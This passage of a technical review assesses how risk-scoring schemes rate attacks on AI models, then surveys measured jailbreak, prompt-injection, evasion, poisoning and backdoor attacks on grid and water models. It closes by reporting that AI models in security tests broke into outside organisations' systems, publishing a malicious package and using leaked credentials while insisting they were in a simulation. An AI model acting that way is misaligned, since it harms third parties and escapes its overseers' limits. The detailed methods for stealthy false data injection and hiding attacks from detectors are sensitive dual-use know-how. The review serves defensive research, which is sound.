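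They write in their summary that attacks other than jailbreaks typically need no privileges, but the poisoning attacks split evenly between "none" and "low" (an entropy of 1). Final scores can also differ a good deal within a group. For prompt injection, CVSS scores ranged from 5.9 to 9.3.

SSVC gives the clearest evidence of a practical problem, because it put 47 of the 56 attacks in its most urgent class, "immediate". One of them flips letters in a word so that a model misclassifies the text. With so many attacks in the same class, a team still doesn't know which to deal with first.

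### Whether low variation is a fault

If the attacks in a group are similar, their scores should be similar too. Eight buffer overflows in internet-facing software would probably all get "network" as well, and that would not show that CVSS is unsuitable for buffer overflows. To show that attacks on models are different, Mansour Bahar and Wazan would have needed to compare them with groups of ordinary flaws. They scored nine ordinary flaws for another purpose, and seven of those also got "network".

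Differences between groups also matter, because an operator has to choose between defending against poisoning and defending against extraction. The table gives the averages of the listed scores.

| Group | Confidentiality (OWASP) | Integrity (OWASP) | DREAD total | CVSS total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box jailbreaks | 4.6 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 7.7 |
| Black-box jailbreaks | 7.9 | 1.8 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| Prompt injection | 4.9 | 7.9 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
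| Evasion | 1.4 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| Model extraction | 8.3 | 1.4 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Membership inference | 8.0 | 1.5 | 6.8 | 8.2 |
| Poisoning | 6.4 | 7.8 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

The ratings for confidentiality and integrity separate many of the groups clearly, but most of that information is lost in the totals. DREAD's averages differ by only 0.4 points. CVSS's averages differ more, but membership inference has the highest. For the distributor, this would make finding out whether a factory's records were in the training data a worse problem than corrupting the load forecast. I think that ranking is a stronger objection to CVSS than the lack of variation within groups.

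Some of the ratings contradict each other. Under CVSS, the second black-box jailbreak on the list scored high for integrity harm and low for confidentiality harm. Under the OWASP system, it scored 1 out of 10 for integrity and 8 for confidentiality.

### Where the scores came from

Such contradictions may reflect the raters more than the scoring systems. Three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI) rated every attack, and Mansour Bahar and Wazan checked the models' reasoning and then averaged the ratings. They argue that experts would have needed months or years to score so many attacks by hand.

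The models' scores differed widely. For the jailbreak in the worked example, their CVSS scores were 8.7, 7.4 and 5.9, a range of 2.8 points, whereas the combined scores for all eight white-box jailbreaks span only 1.6 points, from 6.9 to 8.5. One model rated the harm to confidentiality "high" and the other two rated it "none", so the average became "low", a rating that none of them gave. GPT-4o rated the attack vector "local" for three white-box jailbreaks, which is reasonable for an attacker who holds a copy of the model, but the other two models' ratings determined the combined result.

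The models also gave many attacks the same score. Llama gave seven of the eight white-box jailbreaks a CVSS score of 7.4, and Perplexity gave six of the eight a score of 5.9. When GPT-4o gave two attacks identical OWASP ratings, Mansour Bahar and Wazan asked it for distinct ones, and it changed several numbers. This means they asked the model to produce the variation they wanted to measure.

They tested the method on the nine ordinary flaws, which already had official ratings. The models matched the full CVSS rating for seven of them, but the full SSVC rating for only one. Mansour Bahar and Wazan attribute the differences mainly to changes in technology since the original ratings. That could explain why attackers no longer use a flaw, but not the three changes in technical impact from "total" to "partial". The official CVSS ratings had also been public for years, so the models may have reproduced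 some of them from training data.

The grouping has errors. A paper on leaks of personal information appears under both model extraction and membership inference, so there are only 55 distinct papers. The raters gave it the same DREAD and CVSS totals both times, but its OWASP rating was "high" in one group and "critical" in the other. All eight "model extraction" attacks recover training data, personal details or prompts. None copies a model, so the results don't show how these scoring systems would rate the competitor's copying of the distributor's transformer model.

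Mansour Bahar and Wazan also complain that the scores don't reflect the target's circumstances, but this is partly because of how they used the systems. They scored only the base ratings in CVSS, leaving out the optional environmental ratings that an operator can adjust to its own needs. They applied SSVC as a model's supplier would, rather than using the version for organisations that install software. In that version, users assess how exposed the system is and how a failure would affect people, both of which a power distributor needs to know.

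An indirect prompt injection much like the contractor's hidden line scored 5.9 under the base ratings. The score would be the same whether the assistant summarised alarms or canteen menus. Mansour Bahar and Wazan suggest adding an attack's success rate, which would help with attacks that work only some of the time.

### Scoring systems made for AI

OWASP has since developed the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for AI agents and released version 0.8 in March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). According to Spektion, a security company, AIVSS starts with the CVSS score of a published CVE and combines it with a score for the agent's own risks, a threat multiplier and a factor for existing defences. OWASP intends the score to help organisations decide whether to keep using an agent, limit its features or withdraw it.

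The result should depend on what the agent can do, so the assistant that reads alarms should score higher than the one that reads menus. But few flaws in models themselves have CVE numbers, so an assessor would often have to make up the starting score. That score would also have CVSS's problems, such as the uncertain scope of a jailbreak.

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) begins with a questionnaire about the deployed system. Someone who knows the system fills it in with a particular attacker in mind, such as a customer or an employee. The answers describe the model and its data, how easily this attacker could tamper with them, and how severe each of eleven kinds of harm would be.

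| Property | Harm | Example at the distributor |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Wrong output for inputs the attacker picks | The fraud detector passes the bakery's readings |
| Integrity | Wrong output when a planted trigger appears | The detector passes any account with a certain pattern at 3 am |
| Integrity | Wrong output for one kind of input | Forecasts are too low on cold evenings |
| Privacy | Finding out whether a record was in the training data | A rival learns that the data included a certain factory |
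| Privacy | Inferring general properties of the training data | A rival learns the share of industrial customers |
| Privacy | Reconstructing the training data | A household's consumption history leaks |
| Privacy | Copying the model | A competitor copies the transformer model |
| Availability | More time or energy for every input | All forecasts arrive late |
| Availability | More time or energy for certain inputs | One substation's readings take minutes to process |
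| Availability | More time or energy in training | The yearly retraining takes weeks |
| Availability | Wrong output for every input | No forecast is usable |

Under the integrity rows and the last availability row, wrong outputs harm integrity if they are selective and availability if they affect everything. A detector that misses only the attacks it was poisoned to miss would go under integrity. The list has no entry for misuse, so a jailbreak that harms someone outside the company would be hard to place.

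FRAME then estimates how likely each attack is to succeed. It multiplies the scores for the conditions the attack needs, such as access to the training data, and rescales the products so that they run from 0 to 1. Shapira and colleagues also built a database of success rates from published papers, and FRAME looks there for attacks on similar systems. It treats digital and physical versions of an attack separately:

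likelihood of each version = feasibility × success rate

overall likelihood = 1 − (1 − digital likelihood)(1 − physical likelihood)

risk = 10 × overall likelihood × impact

Suppose the bakery's cable has a feasibility of 0.8 and a success rate of 50%, so the physical likelihood is 0.4. Changing the meter's data electronically is harder, with a feasibility of 0.2, but works 90% of the time, so the digital likelihood is 0.18. The overall likelihood is 1 − 0.6 × 0.82 ≈ 0.51. If the distributor rates the impact at 0.5, the risk is about 2.5 out of 10.

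For an attack with several kinds of harm, the printed formula subtracts each severity from one and multiplies the results. Worse harms would then lower the risk, but Shapira and colleagues write that worse harms raise it. The formula is probably missing a "1 −" at the start. With it, severities of 0.5 and 0.4 combine to 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7.

FRAME can rule out attacks that don't fit the circumstances. For instance, if the attacker sees only a model's final decisions, FRAME assigns zero risk to attacks that need the model's confidence scores. CVSS's base ratings have no comparable step.

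Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six working systems, one each for ranking product reviews, detecting malware in email, steering mobile-phone traffic, rating images, directing satellite beams and judging the relevance of products. For the review system, with a fake buyer as the attacker, the two highest risks were evasion attacks, at 5.98 and 5.59. Two attacks that slow the model down scored 2.85 and 2.74, and copying the model scored 2.68. Developers and researchers who worked with each system then said whether they agreed with its top five risks. Three experts on attacks against machine learning discussed the results as a group and rated overall accuracy 9 out of 10 on average.

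These ratings are weaker evidence than they seem. The developers had supplied the severities used in the ranking, so their agreement with it partly reflected their own input. The experts saw FRAME's answers before judging them, and because they voted as a group, it is unknown how much they would have disagreed individually. It would have been fairer to have them rank the attacks first, or to show them FRAME's ranking beside one from CVSS without saying which was which.

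Other weaknesses would affect a power distributor more. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications in the database, so FRAME would probably have to estimate the success of an attack on a load forecaster from attacks on less similar systems. The estimate would tend to be too high because researchers rarely publish attacks that fail. A check of 50 database records that a language model had extracted from the papers found an average accuracy of 0.8.

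The rescaling also gives the most feasible attack a feasibility of 1, no matter how well the system is protected. The distributor could use the scores to rank attacks on one model, but not to decide which of its models is in most danger.

FRAME has a mistake that would make defences look too effective. To calculate the risk that remains after adversarial training, Shapira and colleagues multiply the old risk by the attack's new success rate, but the old risk already includes the old success rate. If training cuts an attack's success rate from 60% to 30%, a risk of 6 should fall to 3, but their formula gives 1.8.

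### Agreement between people who label incidents

Neither Mansour Bahar and Wazan nor Shapira and colleagues measured whether people working separately would give the same answers. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024, last revised 2026) did so on a small scale in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, for a form that organisations can use to report AI security incidents. In mid-2024 they held calls with twelve experts in areas such as AI testing, the security industry and market oversight, and asked what each would want in a report.

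The form has separate records for vulnerabilities and incidents, and each record can link to several of the other type. If a hidden instruction harmed three distributors that use the same assistant, they would file three incidents and one vulnerability. An assessor could then count all three incidents without counting the vulnerability three times.

A vulnerability record describes the model, its intended use, and the sources of its data, parameters and code. It also identifies the attack and whether the model was the only target. An incident record covers who had access to what, the defences in place, any evidence of intent, the harm, the CIA properties affected and whether other systems might be at risk. For the poisoned load forecast, the data-source field would list the company that supplied the consumption records.

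An event counts as an incident only if it damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and leads to harm, such as injury, disrupted infrastructure, a violation of legal rights or damage to property. If the assistant leaves out a substation's alarms and no harm follows, the distributor records a vulnerability but no incident. Records that use this definition would undercount near misses, which help estimate how often an attack might succeed.

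Two of the researchers first tried the form on 16 incidents and changed some of its questions and wording. Three of them then used the new version to label five incidents from existing databases. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of labels that coders share divided by the number of different labels they use in total:

Jaccard index = shared labels ÷ all different labels

If two coders use six labels each and share five, there are seven different labels and the index is 5/7 ≈ 0.71. The average in the test was also 0.71, with individual incidents between 0.65 and 0.78. By the same measure, the two lists of ATT&CK techniques for the 2015 Ukrainian attack, which share 13 of 28 techniques, score only 0.46. The comparison is rough because everyone using the form answers the same questions, while the people who made the two lists had to decide for themselves which actions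 to include.

Five incidents are too few to show that the form works in general. If one incident in five were of a kind that coders can't label consistently, a random sample of five would include none of that kind about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). The coders had also helped to design the form, so a distributor's staff would probably agree less often. The index also doesn't correct for chance agreement, and two people guessing at a yes-or-no question would agree half the time.

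The coders disagreed most about the kind of harm, a subject in which two of them had much less background than the third. They also disagreed about whether an incident could affect other systems. Bieringer and colleagues take the first disagreement as a sign that coders need guidelines. Guidelines may not resolve the second, because there is no standard way to judge whether an attack on one model would work on another.

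ChatGPT agreed less well with the human coders, with an index of around 0.55. Bieringer and colleagues recommend using language models only to support human labelling. Newer models may do better, but the result is another reason to doubt the scores for the 56 attacks, which came from models of the same period.

In late 2025, ETSI, a European standards organisation, chose the form as the basis for a standard for exchanging AI security information. Bieringer and colleagues describe the standard as established in one place, but elsewhere they write as if ETSI hadn't yet accepted it. In early 2026 they were also collecting comments from another 20 experts to extend the form to AI agents. A standard would get more companies to answer the same questions, but it wouldn't make their answers consistent.

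Early users found the form bureaucratic. It asks for details that a reporter may not know or may not want to share outside the company, and Bieringer and colleagues accept that some organisations will fill in only part of it. The CERT/CC records Howard used had similar gaps.

The form also lets users choose their own attack categories. Bieringer and colleagues used a list from earlier work but say any other framework may serve. One distributor could therefore file the bakery's theft under "evasion", while another could file a theft that used the same trick under "AI model access", an ATLAS tactic. Both would have filled in the form correctly, but a search for either label would find only one of the thefts.

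## Experiments on models used in power and water systems

Scores and labels depend on what people think an attack can do. Researchers have measured the effects of attacks on some of the models that grid and water operators use, mostly in simulation. These effects can be compared with those of false data injection, an attack on power grids that researchers described in 2009 and that doesn't require machine learning.

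### False data injection

A control centre can't directly measure everything it needs to know about a grid. It estimates the missing quantities, such as the voltage angle at each bus (a point where lines meet), from the meters it has. Engineers call this state estimation. There are usually more meters than unknown quantities, so the centre can check the readings against each other. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how an attacker can get false readings past this check. They used a linear approximation of the grid:

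z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of meter readings, x is the unknown state and e is the meters' small errors. The matrix H describes how each reading depends on the state, and follows from the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. The control centre finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, then calculates how much mismatch is left:

residual = ‖z − Hx̂‖

If the residual exceeds a threshold, an alarm sounds.

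Suppose one line supplies two feeders, which carry power to different neighbourhoods. Each feeder has a meter, and a third meter on the supply line reads the total. The rows of H are then (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If the meters read 1, 2 and 3 megawatts, the estimate is (1, 2) and the residual is 0.

If an attacker raises only the first reading by 0.5, the readings no longer add up. The best-fitting estimate is about (1.33, 1.83), which leaves each meter off by about 0.17. The residual is √(3 × 0.17²) ≈ 0.29, so a threshold of 0.1 would detect the attack. But if the attacker also raises the total by 0.5, the readings become 1.5, 2 and 3.5, which add up again. The estimate moves to (1.5, 2) and the residual is still 0.

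The added vector (0.5, 0, 0.5) is H multiplied by (0.5, 0). In general, adding a = Hc to the readings shifts the estimate by c, and the extra terms cancel:

‖(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c)‖ = ‖z − Hx̂‖

No threshold can detect the change, because the residual is exactly what it was before.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the attack is difficult because the attacker has to know H and alter the right meters. On a simulated grid with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, altering four well-chosen meters was enough to introduce some undetected error. Altering ten was enough in most cases to introduce an error of the attacker's choice into one chosen quantity. An attacker who could alter only a random set of meters would need access to 30 to 70% of the grid's meters for a reasonable chance of success.

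To prevent this attack, the operator has to secure one meter for each quantity it estimates, which means two of the three meters in the example. If it secures only the supply-line meter, false readings on the two feeders can still cancel out in the total. On the 300-bus grid, the operator would have to secure about 300 meters.

Real power flows aren't linear, however. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* that a full estimator will generally detect an attack designed with the linear model, but that an attacker with an exact nonlinear model can still leave the residual unchanged.

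The estimator has no defect in any of these cases, because it correctly finds the best fit to false readings. Attacks that need no defect therefore predate attacks on learned models.

### Evasion as a constrained search

Let f be a trained model and z the readings it receives. In an evasion attack, the attacker looks for a change δ that gives

f(z + δ) = the output the attacker wants, with δ in S

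S is the set of changes the attacker can make without being noticed. It may limit which sensors the attacker alters and how far each reading moves, and may require the altered readings to be physically consistent with each other.

False data injection fits the same description if f is the alarm rule and the desired output is "no alarm". The attacker can find a solution directly with algebra, since any vector Hc that changes only the meters they control will work. There is no such formula for a neural network, so the attacker has to search for a change that works, and that change may fail on another model or an hour later.

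| | False data injection | Evasion of a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The grid's layout and line properties, or past readings that reveal them | The model's parameters, its answers to queries, or data for training a stand-in |
| Access | Meters or their messages | The same for a detector, but perhaps only an outside data feed for a forecaster |
| Physical constraints | Readings must agree with the power-flow equations | Readings must match patterns the model has learned, or merely look plausible |
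| Defence | Secure enough meters, or compare the estimate with normal grid states | Secure the inputs, retrain on altered examples, or check the output against another source |

### Hiding an attack from a water system's detector

In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) studied attackers who disturb a water system and alter sensor readings to hide the disturbance. The detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. After training on normal readings, it reproduces them well but reproduces abnormal ones badly, and an alarm sounds when the difference between input and output is too large. This difference serves the same purpose as the residual in state estimation, but the network learns the relations between sensors from data instead of having engineers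 specify them in the matrix H.

The experiments used 43 sensor variables from BATADAL, a simulated water network, and 82 from WADI, a real test plant in Singapore. They compared three ways of hiding a disturbance. In a replay, the attacker sends readings recorded on an earlier, normal day. In an iterative search, the attacker has complete knowledge of the detector and adjusts readings until they no longer trigger the alarm. In the third method, the attacker knows nothing about the detector's internals but trains a second autoencoder on recorded normal data and uses it to make abnormal readings look normal.

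The table gives the detector's recall, the share of attacked time steps that it flagged. "One controller" means the attacker could alter only the sensors connected to a single industrial controller.

| Method | BATADAL, all sensors | BATADAL, one controller | WADI, all sensors | WADI, one controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concealment | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Replay | 0 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.64 |
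| Iterative search | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Second autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.36 |

Replay works very well for an attacker who controls every sensor. On WADI it hardly worked from one controller, because old readings from a few sensors conflict with current readings from the rest. On BATADAL, however, replay from one controller hid almost as much as the other methods, so Erba and colleagues' conclusion that replay fails unless the attacker controls at least 95% of the sensors is too strong.

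The second autoencoder matters most for an operator because an attacker needs so little knowledge to use it. An attacker who had recorded only 16 hours of normal operation at WADI could cut the detector's recall to 0.24 by altering all the sensor readings. Keeping the detector's design secret would therefore give an operator limited protection.

In a live test at the plant, the detector caught four of five disturbances when the attackers did not conceal them and none when they did. The test shows that the attackers' methods are fast enough for real use, but because they controlled all the sensors, it does not show that access to one controller would be enough.

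Erba and colleagues say that adversarial training doesn't apply to this detector because the detector learns only from normal data. They say that authenticating every sensor's signal would prevent the attack, with some drawbacks for normal operations. Authentication is an old defence, and it would also stop someone from forging meter messages for a false data injection.

### Load forecasts and false temperatures

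An attacker may be able to mislead a load forecasting model without tampering with a meter, by falsifying the weather feed that the electricity distributor receives. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Tan and Zhang, 2019) tested this kind of attack on three neural networks trained on hourly Swiss electricity demand from 2015 to 2017 and temperature forecasts for major cities. The attacker could change each temperature by up to 4°F (about 2°C) and tried to push the demand forecast as far as possible in one direction.

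With real temperatures, the forecasts were off by 1.5 to 1.7% on average. An attacker who trained a stand-in model on past data raised this error to between 9 and 13%, and one who could query the real forecaster raised it to between 12 and 13%. The stand-in had the same training data as the real model, which favours the attacker, and the researchers expected the attack to work less well with other data.

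They then simulated a power system with seven generators. Each day, the simulation scheduled generators using the false forecast, then ran them against the real demand. Over ten weeks, the low forecasts led to some customers being cut off on 19 days with the stand-in attack and on 22 days with the query attack. On at least 60 of the 70 days, the scheduled generators couldn't change their output fast enough to follow demand. The researchers give no matching figure for unaltered forecasts, so some of these failures might have happened anyway. The simulation could use only the generators scheduled the day before, whereas a real operator could revise the forecast during the day, start reserve plants or import power, so 19 to 22 days probably overestimates real outages.

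Attacks on load forecasts face much looser physical constraints than false data injection. A false temperature only has to look like plausible weather, not agree with any power flow, and few people would question a weather forecast that is two degrees too warm. Attackers may also be able to query the forecasting model easily. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, a 2025 study, notes that companies increasingly run these models on cloud platforms, where an attacker can query them without breaking into the company's network. It also considers how false load forecasts could affect a distributor's plan for restoring power after an outage.

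Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Repair and Audit*, built a defence for newer forecasters that apply language-model methods to series of numbers. Their system looks for altered consumption readings and tries to repair them before the forecaster uses them. They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

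The best version scored above 0.91 in all six combinations of data and attack method. The anomaly detector built into TimeGPT, a commercial forecaster, never scored above 0.32.

The attacks distorted the data heavily, though. Shi and colleagues measured the distortion by dividing the squared error by the natural variation in the true readings, so replacing every reading with the true average would score 1. The attacked inputs scored at least 2.4, and after repair they still scored about 1.6 or more. On average, the repaired data were therefore further from the true readings than the true average was, although a few nearly constant series could inflate these scores. Repair did reduce the forecast errors, by 9 to 89%. But the system could repair only 55% of the inputs it rejected during rare events, when there were few similar days to compare with and a distributor most needs its forecast.

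### Whether physics protects grid detectors

Since the residual alarm can miss false data injection, researchers have trained models to detect these attacks. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems*, published in August 2026, argues that these models are harder to fool than image classifiers. An attacker who alters a photograph only has to mislead the classifier, but altered grid readings must also obey physical laws and preserve the effect of the original attack. The attacker must therefore do less damage to stay hidden.

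Hoque and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on 1,200 normal states and 1,200 false data injections from a simulated 14-bus grid. Its F1 score, averaged across the two classes, was 0.97. They then searched for other injections that the forest would miss, considering only readings that were possible under the linear power-flow model. The score fell to 0.33, the same as a detector that never raised an alarm would get.

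When some lines had no meters, which made detection harder, the search reduced recall on injections to 0.26. Adversarial training was possible because this detector, unlike the one for water systems, had learned from examples of attacks. It raised recall to 0.53, so the detector still missed nearly half of the injections, and it lowered the score on unaltered data from 0.89 to 0.84. *QSTAformer* (2025) reports a better result for a model that assesses whether a grid's voltage will remain stable. Strong attacks made its accuracy collapse, and adversarial training restored most of it, with an accuracy loss of at most 5%.

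The search by Hoque and colleagues used the detector's estimate of how suspicious each injection looked. An outsider attacking a control room would rarely have that estimate, and test queries might set off an alarm. Physical constraints may help more against attackers who have to design their attacks on a substitute model. In *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026), attacks that respected the power-flow equations stopped working on tree-based models if they had been designed on a different kind of model. Attacks designed on one tree-based model still worked on others in tests with a 118-bus grid, and attackers with full knowledge of a model could still fool it.

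*Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) describes an attacker who doesn't know the measurement matrix H but trains a neural network on past sensor readings to learn how power flows and voltages move together. The network's false readings evaded ten learned detectors 84% of the time on average, and two standard residual tests 83% and 86% of the time. The residual tests probably caught the rest because the network had learned the physics only approximately. The same readings were both a false data injection and an evasion attack, so an analyst limited to one label would have to omit the other.

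### Poisoned training data

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, added readings taken during attacks to the "normal" training data of 11 detectors for a water treatment plant. They added 1 to 10 attack readings per 100 normal ones, chosen either at random or for being closest to the average normal reading. They also added small random errors to normal readings, which had little effect. The table shows F1 for five of the detectors.

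| Detector | How it judges a reading | Clean training data | Worst result after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Tries to reproduce a sequence of 30 readings | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| k-nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-closest training reading | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Fit to the main patterns in the training data | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Support vector machine | Position relative to a boundary around normal readings | 0.81 | 0.75 |
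| Isolation forest | Number of random splits needed to isolate the reading | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The autoencoder's score fell to 0.44 with only 1% added at random. If the training data contain five readings from one attack, k-nearest neighbours will find five close neighbours for the next similar attack and treat it as normal, which explains its result. PCA depends on patterns across the whole data set, so a few bad readings change it less. An operator that chose its detector only by its score on clean data would pick the autoencoder over PCA, but the autoencoder would do worse if anyone had tampered with the plant's archive.

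Ozbek and colleagues didn't search for the most damaging readings, so PCA may not be safe against a cleverer attacker. They cite earlier work in which deliberate poisoning distorted PCA detectors. Most of the clean scores are probably too high, because a random split put neighbouring moments into both training and test data. On a different set of grid data, Hoque and colleagues saw a detector's score drop from 0.96 with shuffled data to 0.80 when they tested it only on later readings.

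The bad readings could also get into the archive by accident, for example if someone merged files carelessly or forgot to label an attack. Avižienis and colleagues would classify the accident and the sabotage as different faults. In both cases the engineer has to clean the archive and retrain the detector, but after sabotage someone also has to find out who had access.

Attackers can also tamper with the data used to train forecasting models. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) examines attacks that raise some past demand figures so that a model trained on them overestimates demand. If someone raised 30% of the figures by 20%, average demand in the records would be 6% too high. The proposed defence is to fit the model in a way that limits the influence of figures that don't match the rest. The paper cites a 2018 cyberattack on a major US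 load-forecast provider as one reason for concern.

A backdoor is harder to find, because the forecaster works normally until a trigger appears in its input. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Intention*, planted backdoors in forecasters of small local energy sources, such as solar panels, and measured the effect on three tasks in running a distribution network. They found that larger forecast errors don't necessarily do more damage. A 10% error at 3 am might cost the distributor almost nothing, while a 5% error at the evening peak could force it to buy expensive power. An assessor who rated the attack by average forecast error would miss this difference.

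Some models choose how much each generator should produce. *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality* (Agah, Li and Mohammadi, 2025) compares how poisoning affects three designs for such models, including one that repairs the model's answer afterwards. A repair step can bring the answer back within the grid's limits, but following it can still waste money.

### What the old categories leave out

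As with the four attacks on the distributor's models, the CIA properties and ATT&CK's impact categories describe the effects of these attacks well enough, and SFR can record a wrong estimate of the grid as a state effect. But none of these schemes has a category for the facts about the model that determined which defences would work.

| Fact about the model | Where it mattered | What it changes |
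|---|---|---|
| Whether it learned from normal data only | The water detector of Erba and colleagues and the grid detector of Hoque and colleagues | Whether developers can use adversarial training |
| How strongly its output depends on each input | The Swiss load forecasts | Which data feeds need a second source |
| What kind of model it is | The 11 detectors of Ozbek and colleagues | How much damage a few bad records can do |
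| Who supplied it and its training data | The backdoored forecasters | Whether good results on clean data are reassuring |
| Which decision uses its output | The backdoored forecasters | When an error is expensive |

The distributor could add these facts to its equipment inventory before any attack, with one entry for each model. Whoever records an incident would then only need to name the model.

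Hoque and colleagues also propose sorting attacks on grids by the data that reveal them, which works whether or not the target is a learned model. Network traffic records reveal attacks that disrupt the usual pattern of messages, and the residual reveals carelessly altered readings. Neither reveals a false data injection that is consistent with the physics of the grid, and combining them didn't help. In real substation traffic, a detector that read only the outer parts of messages caught 87 to 98% of attacks that changed the traffic's structure, but only 11 to 35% of those that changed the values inside the messages. A better model wouldn't fix this, because its input would still lack the altered values.

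One test for consistent injections compared each estimated grid state with the range of states seen in normal operation. On a simulated 118-bus grid, it caught every injection that shifted an angle by at least 0.05 degrees per time step. At 0.02 degrees per step, it caught 24 of 50, while a test that looked for sudden changes caught seven. An attacker could still evade the range test by coordinating false readings at many buses so that the estimate stays within the normal range.

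## Incident reports and current practice

Researchers ran most of their attacks on grid and water models in simulations or test plants. Real incidents could show which attacks people attempt, but few attacks on infrastructure models are public, and much of the recent news about AI and utilities is about other things. Government guidance offers a way to distinguish these cases.

### Three official categories

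In April 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) released guidelines on AI for owners and operators of critical infrastructure, covering three "overarching categories of system-level risk" (DHS, 2024). According to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*, the guidelines build on risk assessments that federal agencies had completed for each sector in January 2024. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), defines the categories most fully.

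| Category | Meaning | Example at the distributor |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks using AI | Someone uses AI to plan, automate, improve or scale up an attack | A criminal has a language model write a phishing email to an engineer |
| Attacks targeting AI systems | Someone manipulates an AI system that supports infrastructure | A supplier poisons the load forecaster |
| Failures in AI design and implementation | Poor planning or execution makes AI malfunction or behave in unintended ways | Thousands of customers install solar panels, and nobody retrains the forecaster |

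The division helps an operator choose who should respond. Mail administrators would handle the phishing email, and whoever maintains the forecaster would handle the solar panels. The division helps less with attacks on models. It puts the bakery's evasion and the supplier's poisoning in the same category, as the CIA properties do, although they need different repairs. The contractor's hidden line could fit all three categories if the contractor used a language model to write it and the display showed the assistant's summary without the full list of alarms.

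GAO examined the 17 assessments that nine lead agencies wrote, one for each of the 16 sectors and one for elections. All 17 identified uses of AI, and 16 fully identified ways to reduce the risks. Only one estimated how likely any of the risks were, and none measured both likelihood and impact. As a result, no agency could fully match its defences to its risks.

The agencies had only 90 days, and GAO also blames the instructions they received. But more time might not have produced good estimates, because "attacks targeting AI systems" is a very broad class with few recorded cases.

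### News about attacks on utilities

In August 2026, the NSA, the FBI and other US agencies warned of a campaign against Siemens S7 controllers, which are small industrial computers that run pumps and similar equipment. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, reports that unidentified attackers were searching for controllers exposed to the internet. To exploit the controllers, they had scripts written with AI and disguised as monitoring tools. The agencies described the activity as reconnaissance and preparation, but also as an "active threat".

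This is an attack using AI. The controllers can be vulnerable without containing any AI, and the campaign relied partly on vulnerabilities that were already known. The older categories therefore apply without much trouble, as do older defences such as taking the controllers off the internet. AI reduces the attacker's effort. If a script that once took a specialist two weeks now takes a beginner one day, the distributor should raise its estimate of how often such attacks will happen, but it doesn't need a new risk type.

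Headlines can blur this distinction. A week after the warning, Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, described a wave of cyber-attacks on utilities. Counting such stories as attacks on AI models would make the total far too high.

Public accounts of someone attacking a utility's own model are much harder to find. The closest may be the 2018 cyber-attack on a US load-forecast provider, but a break-in at a forecasting company does not necessarily corrupt its forecasts. Clearer cases come from outside infrastructure. Kakkad and colleagues describe a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that learned from its conversations. Anyone could message it, and users poisoned it with abusive messages. Within 24 hours it was posting harmful tweets.

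The shortage of reports is weak evidence that attacks are rare. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, point out that technical attacks may be missing from public databases because companies fix the flaws quietly or never detect the attacker. The distributor's fraud detector misses some thefts even without an attack, so nobody would have a particular reason to investigate the bakery.

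Suppose a utility notices 10% of attacks on its models and publicly reports 20% of those it notices. Each attack then has a 2% chance of becoming public. The chance that *n* attacks produce no report at all is:

P(no reports) = 0.98^*n*

This stays above 5% until *n* reaches 149, so with these made-up rates, an absence of reports would be consistent with more than a hundred attacks.

Public databases also mix attacks with accidents. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which considers how to collect and label AI incidents, draws on two schemes. The CSET AI Harm Taxonomy describes an incident's impact and the sector it affected, while MITRE's ATLAS describes what the attacker did. A poisoned forecasting model and a badly maintained one could have identical entries in the CSET taxonomy, but only the poisoned one would appear in ATLAS.

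### Intrusions without a malicious attacker

Some recent incidents involved deliberate break-ins that no person had wanted. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident and gave a longer assessment.

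All four incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which the participant has to break into a practice computer and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | Kept stating that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence against this |
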